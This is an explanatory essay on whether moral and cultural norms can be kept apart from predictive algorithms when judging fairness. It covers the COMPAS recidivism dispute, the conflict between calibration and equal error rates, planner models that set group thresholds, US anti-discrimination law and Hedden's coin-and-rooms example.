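# Can moral, ethical and cultural norms be separated from the algorithm when judging fairness?

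## Algorithms, norms and three questions about separating them

Algorithmic fairness is the field of research on whether computer systems treat people fairly when used in decisions about loans, jobs, medical care or bail. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for solving a problem. Most of the algorithms in this debate come from machine learning, in which a program finds which facts went together with which outcomes in records of past cases and applies the pattern to new people. Concern about fair prediction predates these systems. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of the field's definitions and assumptions, that researchers have studied since the 1960s whether educational tests predict performance fairly.

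A norm is a standard of how people ought to act or be treated. It is moral if it is supposed to bind everyone, and cultural or social if it holds in a particular community. Almost everyone agrees that norms matter to a decision about bail or a loan, but people disagree about where they come in. On one view, the algorithm is like a thermometer, and moral questions arise only when somebody acts on the reading. On another, the algorithm already contains moral choices. People mean at least three different things by the claim that norms can stay apart from the algorithm (*separation*, for short).

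### A loan decision in two steps

*On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) describes a decision system as having two parts. A predictive model uses facts about a person to estimate something unknown, and a decision rule turns that estimate into an action.

Beigang's example is a bank that knows each applicant's annual income in thousands of dollars and their repayment record, coded 0 for no late payments, 1 for some and 2 for many. The model multiplies the income by −0.05 and the record by 1.5, adds the results, and passes the sum through the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Alice earns $35,000 and has never paid late, so her sum is −1.75. The logistic function turns this into a score of 0.148, meaning a 14.8% chance that she will default. The bank's decision rule grants a loan when the score is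 below a threshold of 30% and refuses it otherwise, so Alice gets her loan.

Small changes show what each part does. An applicant with Alice's income and some late payments would get a score of about 44% from the predictive model, and the bank would refuse. (In this formula, one step down in the repayment record weighs as much as $30,000 of yearly income.) A more cautious bank with a threshold of 10% would turn Alice away using the same model and the same score of 14.8%.

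To see where a threshold comes from, suppose a bank gains G when a borrower repays a loan and loses L when the borrower defaults. If the default risk is p, lending pays on average when (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). A threshold of 30% therefore suits a bank that loses about 2.3 times as much on a default as it gains on a good loan. Repayment records can help estimate G and L, but they can't settle whether the bank should count only its own money or also what a refusal would do to Alice.

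In real systems, a person such as a loan officer or a judge often fills the role of the decision rule, weighing the score along with other factors.

### Where a norm could enter

The threshold is the most visible place for a norm, but some norms enter well before the score exists. The bank in the example predicts default, but it could have predicted profit, or whether the loan would leave the borrower better off. The outcome that a model learns to predict is its target variable, and somebody has to pick it. This is easy for a spam filter, because people roughly agree on what spam is. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) contrasts that with a company that wants software to find "good employees" and must first define what that means. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, gives a sharper example, in which an employer trains a model to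 find applicants who would accept a low salary. Two applicants would then count as alike if they would accept equally low salaries, whatever their skill.

The training data raise two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is error. Mitchell and colleagues note that some repayment records cover only loans from formal institutions, so they understate the reliability of immigrant communities in which people more often borrowed informally. A bank could correct this on grounds of accuracy. The second is deciding which accurate information lenders should use. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, even though an older bankruptcy may still help to predict default. The rule reflects a view about how long a bankruptcy should count against a person.

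Training also needs a loss function, a formula that scores the model's mistakes so that the program can search for the weights that make the total smallest. The usual formulas give the same mistake the same score, no matter whom it affects. Mitchell and colleagues object that refusing someone a loan for education is likely to do a different kind of harm from refusing a similar sum for a vacation home.

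The last is use, meaning what the institution does with the result. A bank that can only grant or refuse a loan has fewer options than one that can also offer a longer loan at lower interest. A perfectly even distribution of refusals does not show whether refusal was an acceptable option.

These are places where a norm *could* enter. A defender of separation can reply that an engineer may choose the loss function for accuracy alone, or that choosing the target is the client's job and not part of the algorithm. To assess these replies, we need to know which claim about separation they defend.

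### Description, assessment and design

The claim that norms can be separated from the algorithm may mean three things. As a description, it means that algorithms contain no value judgments. As a claim about assessment, it means that one can judge whether an algorithm is fair without bringing in outside norms. As a claim about design, it means that norms ought to stay out of the algorithm and that someone else should apply them.

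An algorithm is *value-laden* if nobody can design or choose it without making a value judgment. A program that puts words in alphabetical order is not value-laden, since only one output is correct. Predictive algorithms are harder to classify. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, separates three questions. The first is whether algorithms run without any human influence. Johnson thinks they obviously do not, because the data reflect social patterns. The second is whether engineers in fact keep values out of their designs. The third is whether even an ideal engineer, free of commercial pressure, could do so, which remains an open question even if real engineers do not.

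The word "value" is also ambiguous. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses cognitive values, such as a preference for systems that use few resources. These values are vague enough that two data scientists can share one and still build different systems. A model that reflected only such values would contain no moral norm, so evidence that builders make choices does not by itself show that they make moral choices.

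A person can answer yes to one of the three questions and no to another. A programmer may be convinced that every threshold reflects a judgment about whose losses count, and therefore ship the software with the threshold blank, so that the users must set it and answer for it. This programmer rejects separation as a description of working systems but accepts it as a rule for designing them. Someone else may grant that a bank's priorities shaped the choice of target, yet hold that checking the model's scores against actual defaults requires only arithmetic, not a moral premise. A third person may think that today's algorithms contain no norms at all and object to them for that reason.

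Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should change how an institution uses a prediction, but not the formula that produces it. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that a predictive algorithm should be judged by its own standard, which is that a score should be equally strong evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Johnson argues that values are built into how these algorithms work, so that even the ideal engineer could not remove them. Others want designers to write moral norms into the system on purpose. Still others maintain that fairness belongs to courts, banks and other institutions, and that a formula by itself is neither fair nor unfair. These views are not all rivals. Johnson's view is about description, Hedden's is about assessment, and that of Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues is about design. Much of the apparent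 disagreement comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another.

### The COMPAS dispute

The case that brought the subject to public attention concerned assessment. On 23 May 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues accused COMPAS, a widely used court software product from Northpointe, of bias against Black defendants. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) uses a questionnaire to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and does not take race as an input.

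ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, rated in 2013 and 2014, kept the people rated before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and the reporters treated any higher score as a flag. The table gives their counts for Black and white defendants, with percentages rounded.

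| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% (2,174 of 3,696) | 35% (854 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Flags that proved correct | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

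The charge of bias rested on the two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted property, here a new arrest, who are wrongly flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people with that property who are missed. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

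Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data processing error that had inflated the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the base rates and the share of flags that were correct. It has little effect on the error rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among those who did not, so the relative size of the two groups doesn't matter. The finding about error rates that started the dispute therefore still holds.

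Northpointe rejected the conclusion. The vendor's published statement, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, cites "predictive parity" in its subtitle. A tool has predictive parity when the same share of flagged people in every group turn out to have the predicted property. By the reporters' own counts, the shares were close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by academic researchers, also concluded that the reporters had failed to show racial bias.

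Northpointe argued that unbiased scoring should be expected to produce unequal error rates when groups differ in their distribution of scores. ProPublica replied in July 2016 that this was true but incomplete, and asked readers to consider the position of a defendant whom the tool had wrongly classed as a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that the same system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

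### What the measures measure

Both sides divided the same counts by different totals, and it is easy to choose the wrong total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number flagged, but the denominator should be the number of people without the property being predicted. Dividing by the number flagged gives 37% for Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% for white defendants (349 of 854), which reverses the direction of the disparity ProPublica reported. ProPublica makes a similar mistake in one sentence of its July reply, where it presents the 45% as a share of the Black defendants rated higher risk.

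Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines scores as calibrated within groups if, in each group, the share of people with a given score who turn out positive equals that score. If a bank gives some men and some women a 20% default risk, about a fifth of each group should default. COMPAS ratings run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so they cannot meet this definition as it stands. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version, which requires only that people with the same rating reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and finds that COMPAS roughly satisfies it.

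Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity. For example, a system with a threshold of 50% might flag only people who score 60% in one group and only people who score 90% in another. If the scores are calibrated, they are accurate for both groups, but 60% of flags are correct in the first group and 90% in the second.

Statistical parity does not depend on outcomes. It requires that equal shares of each group receive the favourable result. COMPAS fell far short of this, flagging 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants, but neither camp made that disparity the main issue. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to hiring or admissions, where the law may call for proportional numbers, but hard to justify as a requirement on predictions of crime.

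### Why the measures conflict

One might hope that a better tool would satisfy everybody. In general it cannot, and whole numbers of people are enough to show why.

Suppose that in one group of 100 defendants 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 will. Suppose also that the tool works equally well in both, in that it flags 60% of those who will reoffend and 60% of its flags are correct.

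| | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags (60% of these) | 30 | 12 |
| All flags (60% correct) | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms | 20 | 8 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the example assumes no prejudice. The first group has more reoffenders, so when flags are equally reliable in both groups, it has more flags and more false alarms. Those false alarms are also spread among fewer people who will not reoffend.

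Trying to repair the inequality moves it somewhere else. To bring the first group down to a 10% false positive rate, the tool may make only five false alarms there. If 60% of its flags must still be correct, it can correctly flag only seven or eight people, and it will miss more than forty of the fifty reoffenders. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 40% is impossible because 32 false alarms would require 48 correct flags, and the group has only 20 reoffenders. The tool could instead have equal error rates in both groups, flagging 60% of reoffenders and 10% of the others. Then a flag would be right for 30 of 35 people in the first group and for 12 of 20 in the second, and a judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag on someone from the first group more seriously.

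Chouldechova puts the relation into one equation. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flags that are correct, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives. With the COMPAS base rates, equalizing both measures would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was 1.9, so most of the gap that ProPublica found would have appeared in any tool with those two equalities. Some critics thought the reporters' cutoff was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at that cutoff as well.

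Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores that does not involve a threshold. Its three conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who turn out positive, and equal average scores across groups for people who turn out negative. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so it also applies to a panel of human experts.

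The base rates are also open to question. In the COMPAS data they are rates of new arrest, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a group whose offences more often lead to arrest will look more criminal in the records, whatever its members did. The arithmetic holds for any target variable, so it is not evidence that the target was a good one.

The theorem also does not rank the measures. It shows that certain equalities cannot all hold at once, but this alone does not imply that every algorithm is unfair, since some of the equalities may have no moral weight. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one over another, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle the choice, because both sides can invoke it. The vendor can say that two people with the same rating should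 be equally likely to reoffend, while the reporters can say that two people who will not reoffend should be equally likely to be flagged. Choosing between these views requires a further premise about what the people concerned are owed.

The consequences of a flag also bear on the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument based on a hypothetical case in which COMPAS decides who gets beneficial services instead of who stays in jail. The counts would be the same, but a Black defendant who was mistakenly flagged would now receive help. The stronger complaint might then come from white reoffenders, since the 48% whom the tool rated low risk would go without.

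## The case for keeping norms in the decision and out of the prediction

The people who use an algorithm's score decide whether a flag leads to jail or to help, and some economists and computer scientists conclude that fairness should be dealt with in that decision too. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument, claiming that a preference for fairness should not change the predictive model. They were criticizing the common practice of "blinding" an algorithm by withholding race from it, which they thought could do harm.

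### Why two planners would want the same model

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, set out the fullest version of the argument. They imagine a planner, meaning a decision-maker who wants what is best for society, with fewer places than applicants. The places might be jobs, loans or seats at a college. The planner estimates each applicant's chance of success and rates every possible set of admissions with a welfare function:

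welfare = the sum, over everyone admitted, of (weight of the person's group × the person's chance of success)

A planner who is indifferent between groups gives each a weight of 1, while one who cares about equity gives a disadvantaged group a larger weight, so that a success in that group counts for more.

Once a planner has decided how many people to take from each group, welfare is highest when the planner takes the applicants with the best chances in each. This holds whatever the groups' weights are, because everyone in a group carries the same weight. Both planners therefore need an accurate ranking within each group, and the same predictive model provides it. They disagree only about how many people to take from each group.

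The planner multiplies each applicant's estimated chance of success by the group's weight and admits people from the highest result down until the places run out. Suppose the last person admitted has a weighted chance of 0.6. Applicants from a group with a weight of 1 then need a 60% chance of success, while those from a group with a weight of 1.25 need only 48%, since 1.25 × 0.48 = 0.6. The planner's concern for equity changes the threshold for admission but not the estimates.

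In the 2018 version, the planner also valued the disadvantaged group's share of the places for its own sake. This does not change the result, because a planner who wants a certain share still wants to fill it with the most promising applicants.

Many computer scientists instead defined a fair predictive model, for instance one that satisfies statistical parity, and then searched for the most accurate model that met the definition. Rambachan and colleagues object that people care about who ends up with the places, and that a model can meet such a definition and still lead to unequal results. A constraint on training may also destroy information by keeping facts from the model that the planner could otherwise have used or ignored when making the decision.

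### What adding race does

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues tested the idea on college admissions and found that including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

Suppose every applicant has a baseline 50% chance of graduating, which rises with a high test score or strong school grades. Among majority students, a high test score adds 20 percentage points and strong grades add 10. Among minority students, a high test score adds 10 and strong grades add 20. A model that is not given group membership and is trained almost entirely on majority students will apply the majority's pattern to everyone.

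The college admits anyone whose predicted chance of graduating is at least 65%. Ten minority applicants have only a high test score, and twenty have only strong grades. The blind model predicts 70% for the ten and 60% for the twenty, so the college admits the ten, of whom about six will graduate. A model that includes group membership predicts 60% for the ten and 70% for the twenty, so the college admits the twenty instead, of whom about fourteen will graduate. With the second model, the college admits more minority students and a larger share of them graduate.

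Including race could also lower a disadvantaged group's scores, if its members had done worse than other people with the same record. The argument still holds, because the planner can lower the group's threshold to compensate, while errors in ranking people within the group are much harder to correct afterwards.

*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) gives some independent support for this case. The study trained ranking models on repeated random samples from the same data and checked how far each applicant's rank moved. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. But the rankings were unstable under every policy, which complicates the finding. At most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%, while a perfectly stable method would have put the same 20% there each time.

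The economists' planner avoids this problem by starting from exact prior beliefs, which together with the data determine a single best estimate for each applicant. Developers rarely have such beliefs. They may find several models that are about equally accurate but rank people differently. A planner who cares about equity could then choose among these models on that basis while losing almost no accuracy. So the argument gives the planner no reason to accept a less accurate model, but it doesn't quite show that fairness should never affect the choice of model.

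### A threshold from two costs

If norms belong in the decision rule, one should be able to find them there. In the simplest case, they are two costs.

Suppose a court must decide whether to detain a defendant, and the score p is the chance that the defendant will commit a new offence if released. Detaining someone who would not have reoffended is a false alarm, with cost F. Releasing someone who does reoffend is a miss, with cost M. The calculation is the one behind the bank's threshold, with F in place of the gain G and M in place of the loss L. Detention costs less on average when pM > (1 − p)F, or

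p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for jailing a defendant is 0.25. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. A defendant with a score of 0.4 is jailed under the first valuation and released under the second, even though everyone agrees on the score.

The threshold can move for reasons unrelated to the applicants. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, consider a bank that could put its money into another line of business instead. Suppose a repaid loan earns 30, a default loses 70 and the other business would earn 5. If p is now the chance of repayment, lending is worthwhile when 30p − 70(1 − p) > 5, so p must be above 75%. Without the alternative, the threshold would be 70%. An applicant with a 72% chance of repaying is therefore refused because the bank has a better use for the money. The paper points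 out that a system that is fair at one threshold may not be fair at another, so certifying the model once is not enough.

A decision-maker can weigh the same error differently for different people. For example, a court might think it worse to wrongly detain someone who looks after small children. Rambachan and colleagues allow for this by letting the weights in their welfare function depend on any recorded characteristic, and the thresholds then vary with it.

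### Biased records

One worry is that the records may reflect prejudice. An employer who wants productive workers may have only performance reviews to go on, and managers may have marked one group down. Rambachan and colleagues argue that the planner should still train the model to predict the reviews as accurately as possible and correct for the prejudice afterwards. If the planner believes that the reviews understate productivity by ten points for everyone in one group, it can set that group's threshold ten points lower. It would discard the reviews only if it believed they carried no information about productivity.

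The planner cannot tell from the reviews alone how biased they are, so that belief has to come from somewhere else. If managers marked down only some women, such as those with young children, lowering the threshold for all women still leaves women ranked in the wrong order. The planner then needs to know whom the managers underrated and by how much. The formal result assumes the planner has definite beliefs about this, but in practice those beliefs may be wrong or hotly disputed.

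But prejudice in the records does not always carry over to the model. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes judges who release Black defendants only if they pose a lower risk than the white defendants they release. The records show who failed to appear in court, but only among defendants whom a judge released, and in that group the Black defendants are less likely to fail to appear. A model trained to predict failures to appear would learn this and treat Black defendants more favourably than the judges did. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions would instead copy their prejudice.

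### Different faults, different remedies

Beigang makes a similar distinction between predictions and decisions, based on their purposes. A prediction can be judged for accuracy, but a decision can't. Predictions go wrong morally when they contain systematic errors about a group, while decisions hand out benefits or burdens and go wrong when the resulting distribution is unjust.

One of Beigang's examples is an algorithm that recommends which former offenders the authorities should monitor more closely. Its only input is where people live. Residents of one neighbourhood get a score of 0.2, residents of another get 0.8, and anyone above 0.7 is monitored. There are four white and four non-white people, and two in each group will reoffend. Most of the non-white people live in the neighbourhood that scores 0.8, so those who will not reoffend have an average score of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for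 their white counterparts. If people who will reoffend deserve to be monitored, the decision rule is not at fault, and the remedy is a better model.

In the other example, a university predicts success from school grades. Applicants with an A or a B get 0.8 and everyone else gets 0.4, and the university admits those above 0.7. The model picks out exactly the students who would succeed, yet the university admits two of the four applicants without dyslexia and only one of the four with it. Somebody who thinks that dyslexia should not affect a person's chances will call this unjust, and perfect predictions would lead to the same admissions. The university would have to change its decision rule, perhaps by using a lower threshold for dyslexic applicants. (Here the economists' point about rankings matters, because the other three dyslexic applicants all have a score of 0.4, so a lower threshold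 would let in all of them or none.)

These examples suggest testing whether the distribution would be acceptable if the predictions were perfect. If it would not, the decision rule is at fault. Beigang's reply to a common objection to statistical parity follows the same reasoning. The objection is that even a perfect predictor of defaults would violate parity whenever groups default at different rates. Beigang replies that statistical parity only makes sense as a standard for distributing things. Whether it suits loans, school places or punishments depends on what is being distributed.

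Beigang only partly agrees with the economists. Their planner cares only about accuracy, while Beigang's monitoring example judges the model by whether average scores are equal across groups among people with the same outcome. When base rates differ, the most accurate model will usually fail that test, so requiring equal averages usually means accepting a less accurate model. Beigang uses the test as an illustration and leaves open which standard is right. People who agree that distributive norms belong in the decision can therefore still disagree about whether fairness sets a separate requirement for the prediction.

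Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, use "fairness" for predictions and "justice" for allocations. They consider predictions fair if the errors do not depend systematically on anything about the person, whether or not the data record it. They consider an allocation just if it follows a well-justified principle, and they discuss equality, desert, need and efficiency. A bank that lends to the people most likely to repay may be following a defensible principle of desert and still treat women unfairly, because its model underrates them. Kuppler and colleagues conclude that fairness and justice do not conflict and that an institution can have both. This seems right as a point about concepts, but their standard for predictions is extremely demanding, because nobody can check whether a model's errors depend on characteristics that were never recorded.

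### Who answers for what

Scantamburlo and colleagues attribute fairness to the whole system, meaning the model together with the decision rule, and reject the idea that a prediction can be fair or unfair. They reason that a prediction does nothing to anyone until somebody acts on it. On this view, discrimination can arise from the COMPAS model only when judges use its scores. They set aside the philosophical position that people can wrong others simply by what they believe about them. Anyone who holds that position could object to an insulting prediction even if no one ever used it.

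Scantamburlo and colleagues propose dividing responsibility between a *prediction-modeler*, often a software company or data science team, and a *decision-maker*, such as a bank manager or doctor. The modeller owes the decision-maker a robust and meaningful prediction, along with the information needed to deal with fairness. The decision-maker chooses which groups to compare, which measure of fairness to use and how much profit or efficiency to give up for it. Modellers usually know too little about the setting to make these choices, and Scantamburlo and colleagues doubt that modellers are competent to settle the moral questions.

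There is also reason to be wary of building fairness into the training, because it works only if the modeller knows in advance how the decision-maker will use the output. A bank that later changes its threshold may undo the effect. Separating prediction from decision also constrains vendors, since a company that supplies only "approve" or "refuse" has already made the decision-maker's choice.

Separating norms from predictions can also help a person who has been turned down. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, distinguish a bank's norms from its beliefs. The norms include the aim of lending to people who will repay and the threshold for approving a loan. They regard the threshold as an ethical choice because it sets how much risk of error the bank will accept (philosophers call this inductive risk). They take these norms as given and ask what evidence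 should change the bank's mind by its own standards. Such evidence might include a mistake in the applicant's data or information the model ignored.

They also count disagreement among equally well-supported models, which makes it harder to separate the prediction from the decision. Suppose two such models put an applicant on opposite sides of the threshold. The bank can't tell from the evidence which model to believe, so somebody has to decide whether the applicant gets the benefit of the doubt. That choice is about how to treat people, and it comes up before the bank has an agreed score to compare with the threshold.

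### Could another method do better?

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider every possible rule for making a yes-or-no decision from a person's data. A rule is on the Pareto frontier if no other rule does better on fairness or on the decision-maker's own goals without doing worse on the other. They prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier applies a separate threshold for each group to the probability of the predicted outcome. For those measures, a cleverly trained model therefore cannot offer a better compromise between fairness and performance than the best rules of this kind.

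In the most basic case, the proof supposes that a bank's rule for some group is not a threshold. The bank can then refuse a few applicants with a lower chance of repaying and accept a few with a higher chance, in proportions that keep the group's average benefit the same. This raises profit without changing the fairness measure, so the old rule was not on the frontier. The result holds whether designers adjust the data, the training or the final decision. A model with fairness built into its training can therefore at best match an accurate score with group thresholds. Because it may well match it, the theorem does not show that such training is always a mistake.

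Wilms and Heitz also found cases in which the best rule accepts people below a threshold and refuses those above it. Suppose a bank must lend so that the same share of borrowers repays in each of two groups. In one group, half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have an 80% chance. In the other, everyone has an 80% chance. The bank can comply by refusing the safest applicants in the first group. The economists' planner would never do this, because in their welfare function a better chance of success always counts in a person's favour. So the advice to take the best applicants within each group depends on which kind of equality is required. Even in this case, the bank has no reason to want a less accurate model.

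### When the planner does not control the decision

Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on its assumptions. The planner must value the outcome that the model predicts, or know how that outcome differs from the one it values. Often nobody has defined the outcome precisely, and a data scientist picks a convenient one, such as medical costs in place of health. The planner must also make the decisions itself. In practice a private firm usually makes them, and some firms may want to discriminate.

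Rambachan and colleagues therefore model a regulator who can tell firms only which characteristics they may use. When people make the decisions unaided, allowing more characteristics helps honest firms predict better but also gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen out a group. Because the regulator cannot tell which firms are which, some discrimination always remains.

Algorithms change this if firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, which Rambachan and colleagues call an algorithmic audit. The regulator can then see which characteristics predict the outcome, permit those and forbid the rest. In the model, discrimination falls to zero. If firms disclose only the decision rule, the regulator is no better off, because it still cannot tell whether a firm uses a characteristic to predict performance or to keep people out.

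In the proof, the regulator also forbids the use of group membership itself. This doesn't make predictions worse in the model, because the model assumes that groups do not differ once the other relevant characteristics are known. That is a strong assumption, and it fits poorly with the earlier finding that including race improved college admissions. Race can improve a prediction only if people of different races with otherwise identical records differ in their chances, and in that case the regulator's ban makes predictions less accurate.

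### Whether the law allows group thresholds

In the United States, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that an institution may use different thresholds for different groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests, or to adjust the scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so an American college can no longer simply add race to its model and lower the threshold for one group. By contrast, the Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people claim discrimination for lacking a disability, which leaves more room for a policy like the one in the dyslexia example.

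Withholding race from the model is not a safe alternative. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports a consensus that blinding a model to race or sex will not prevent discriminatory effects. Blinding can also make bias harder to detect and sometimes makes it worse. There is also a legal argument that designers can consider race in some ways without discriminating, and that courts should require the heavy justification demanded of affirmative action only when a particular step does discriminate. Setting a lower threshold for one race is about the hardest step to defend on these grounds.

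Another part of American law has pushed institutions towards more equal results. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. This gives employers and lenders a reason to look for rules that serve their purposes with less inequality. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, through Executive Order 14281. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But these changes have reduced the federal pressure for equal results, and they have not made group thresholds any more lawful.

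Unlike the economists' planner, an institution that wants more equal results but must use one threshold for everyone is left mainly with adjusting the score. Suppose a high test score predicts success but few minority applicants have one. A college could admit more of them by leaving the test out of its model, with some loss of accuracy, although it is disputed whether a college may lawfully do so for that purpose. A designer may not even need to know who belongs to which group. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a model, trained with fairness as one of its goals, that ended up applying group-specific thresholds without access to the protected characteristic. A ban on different thresholds in the decision can therefore lead designers to put the same norm into the predictive model, where it is harder to see.

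## The case for judging a predictive algorithm by a standard of its own

It would help to know whether a predictive model is unfair before adjusting it to make it fairer. Unequal results are not enough to show this, since they may come from the decision rule or from injustices that the data record accurately. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Hedden argues that a predictive algorithm can be fair even if the society around it is not, and that it can fail most of the measures in the COMPAS dispute without being unfair to anyone.

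Hedden is concerned only with unfairness to a person because of their group membership. An employer who turns down a candidate over poor eye contact may be treating that person unfairly, but not in this sense, as long as eye contact is unrelated to group membership.

### People, coins and rooms

One perfectly fair case that lacks a property is enough to show that fairness does not require that property. Real predictions about people are too contentious for this, so Hedden uses coins. Everyone in a population gets a weighted coin at random and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm has to predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

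No other method would do better on average. The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the one fact that matters, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

Each room holds 20 people. In room A, twelve have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. Then nine of the twelve and one of the eight get heads in room A. In room B, six of the people with 0.6 coins and four of the people with 0.4 coins get heads. The base rate is therefore 50% in both rooms.

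| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10, or 30% | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10, or 10% | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Predictions of heads that prove correct | 9 of 12, or 75% | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Predictions of tails that prove correct | 7 of 8, or 87.5% | 6 of 10, or 60% |
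| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| All wrong predictions | 4 of 20, or 20% | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20, or 60% | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

In room A, ten people get tails. The algorithm predicted heads for three of them, all with a 0.75 coin, so the false positive rate is 30%. Ten people also get tails in room B, where the algorithm predicted heads for four of them, all with a 0.6 coin, so the rate is 40%.

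Each row gives a figure that somebody has proposed must be the same for every group if an algorithm is fair. This algorithm fails all ten tests, even though the base rates are equal. It passes only the eleventh test that Hedden considers, calibration within groups, because in each room 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the other scores match the outcomes in the same way. The figures differ between the rooms because the coins in room B are closer to even and therefore harder to predict. The same could happen with loans if one group consisted mostly of obviously safe or risky applicants and another mostly of borderline ones.

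Hedden concludes that none of these criteria, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair. Violating the others may still be evidence of unfairness. For example, unequal error rates might lead an auditor to discover that a tool relies on race. The strength of this evidence depends on how many borderline cases each group contains. On this view, the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found is a reason to investigate COMPAS but does not show that it is unfair.

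Scantamburlo and colleagues would object that a prediction is neither fair nor unfair until somebody acts on it. Hedden replies that the coin predictions would still be fair even if one attached prizes and penalties to them. People may also be able to wrong someone merely by what they believe. For example, in 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club when a woman, apparently assuming he worked there, handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat.

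### Why a score should mean the same for everyone

The coin case does not count against calibration, but it gives no reason to require it. The usual reason is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for each group, as Hellman puts it in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Suppose 90% of men with a score of 0.8 reoffend but only 20% of women with that score do. A judge would have to know a defendant's sex to interpret the score. A judge who took it at face value would treat the women as far more dangerous than they are. To Hedden, this looks like treating people differently because of their group.

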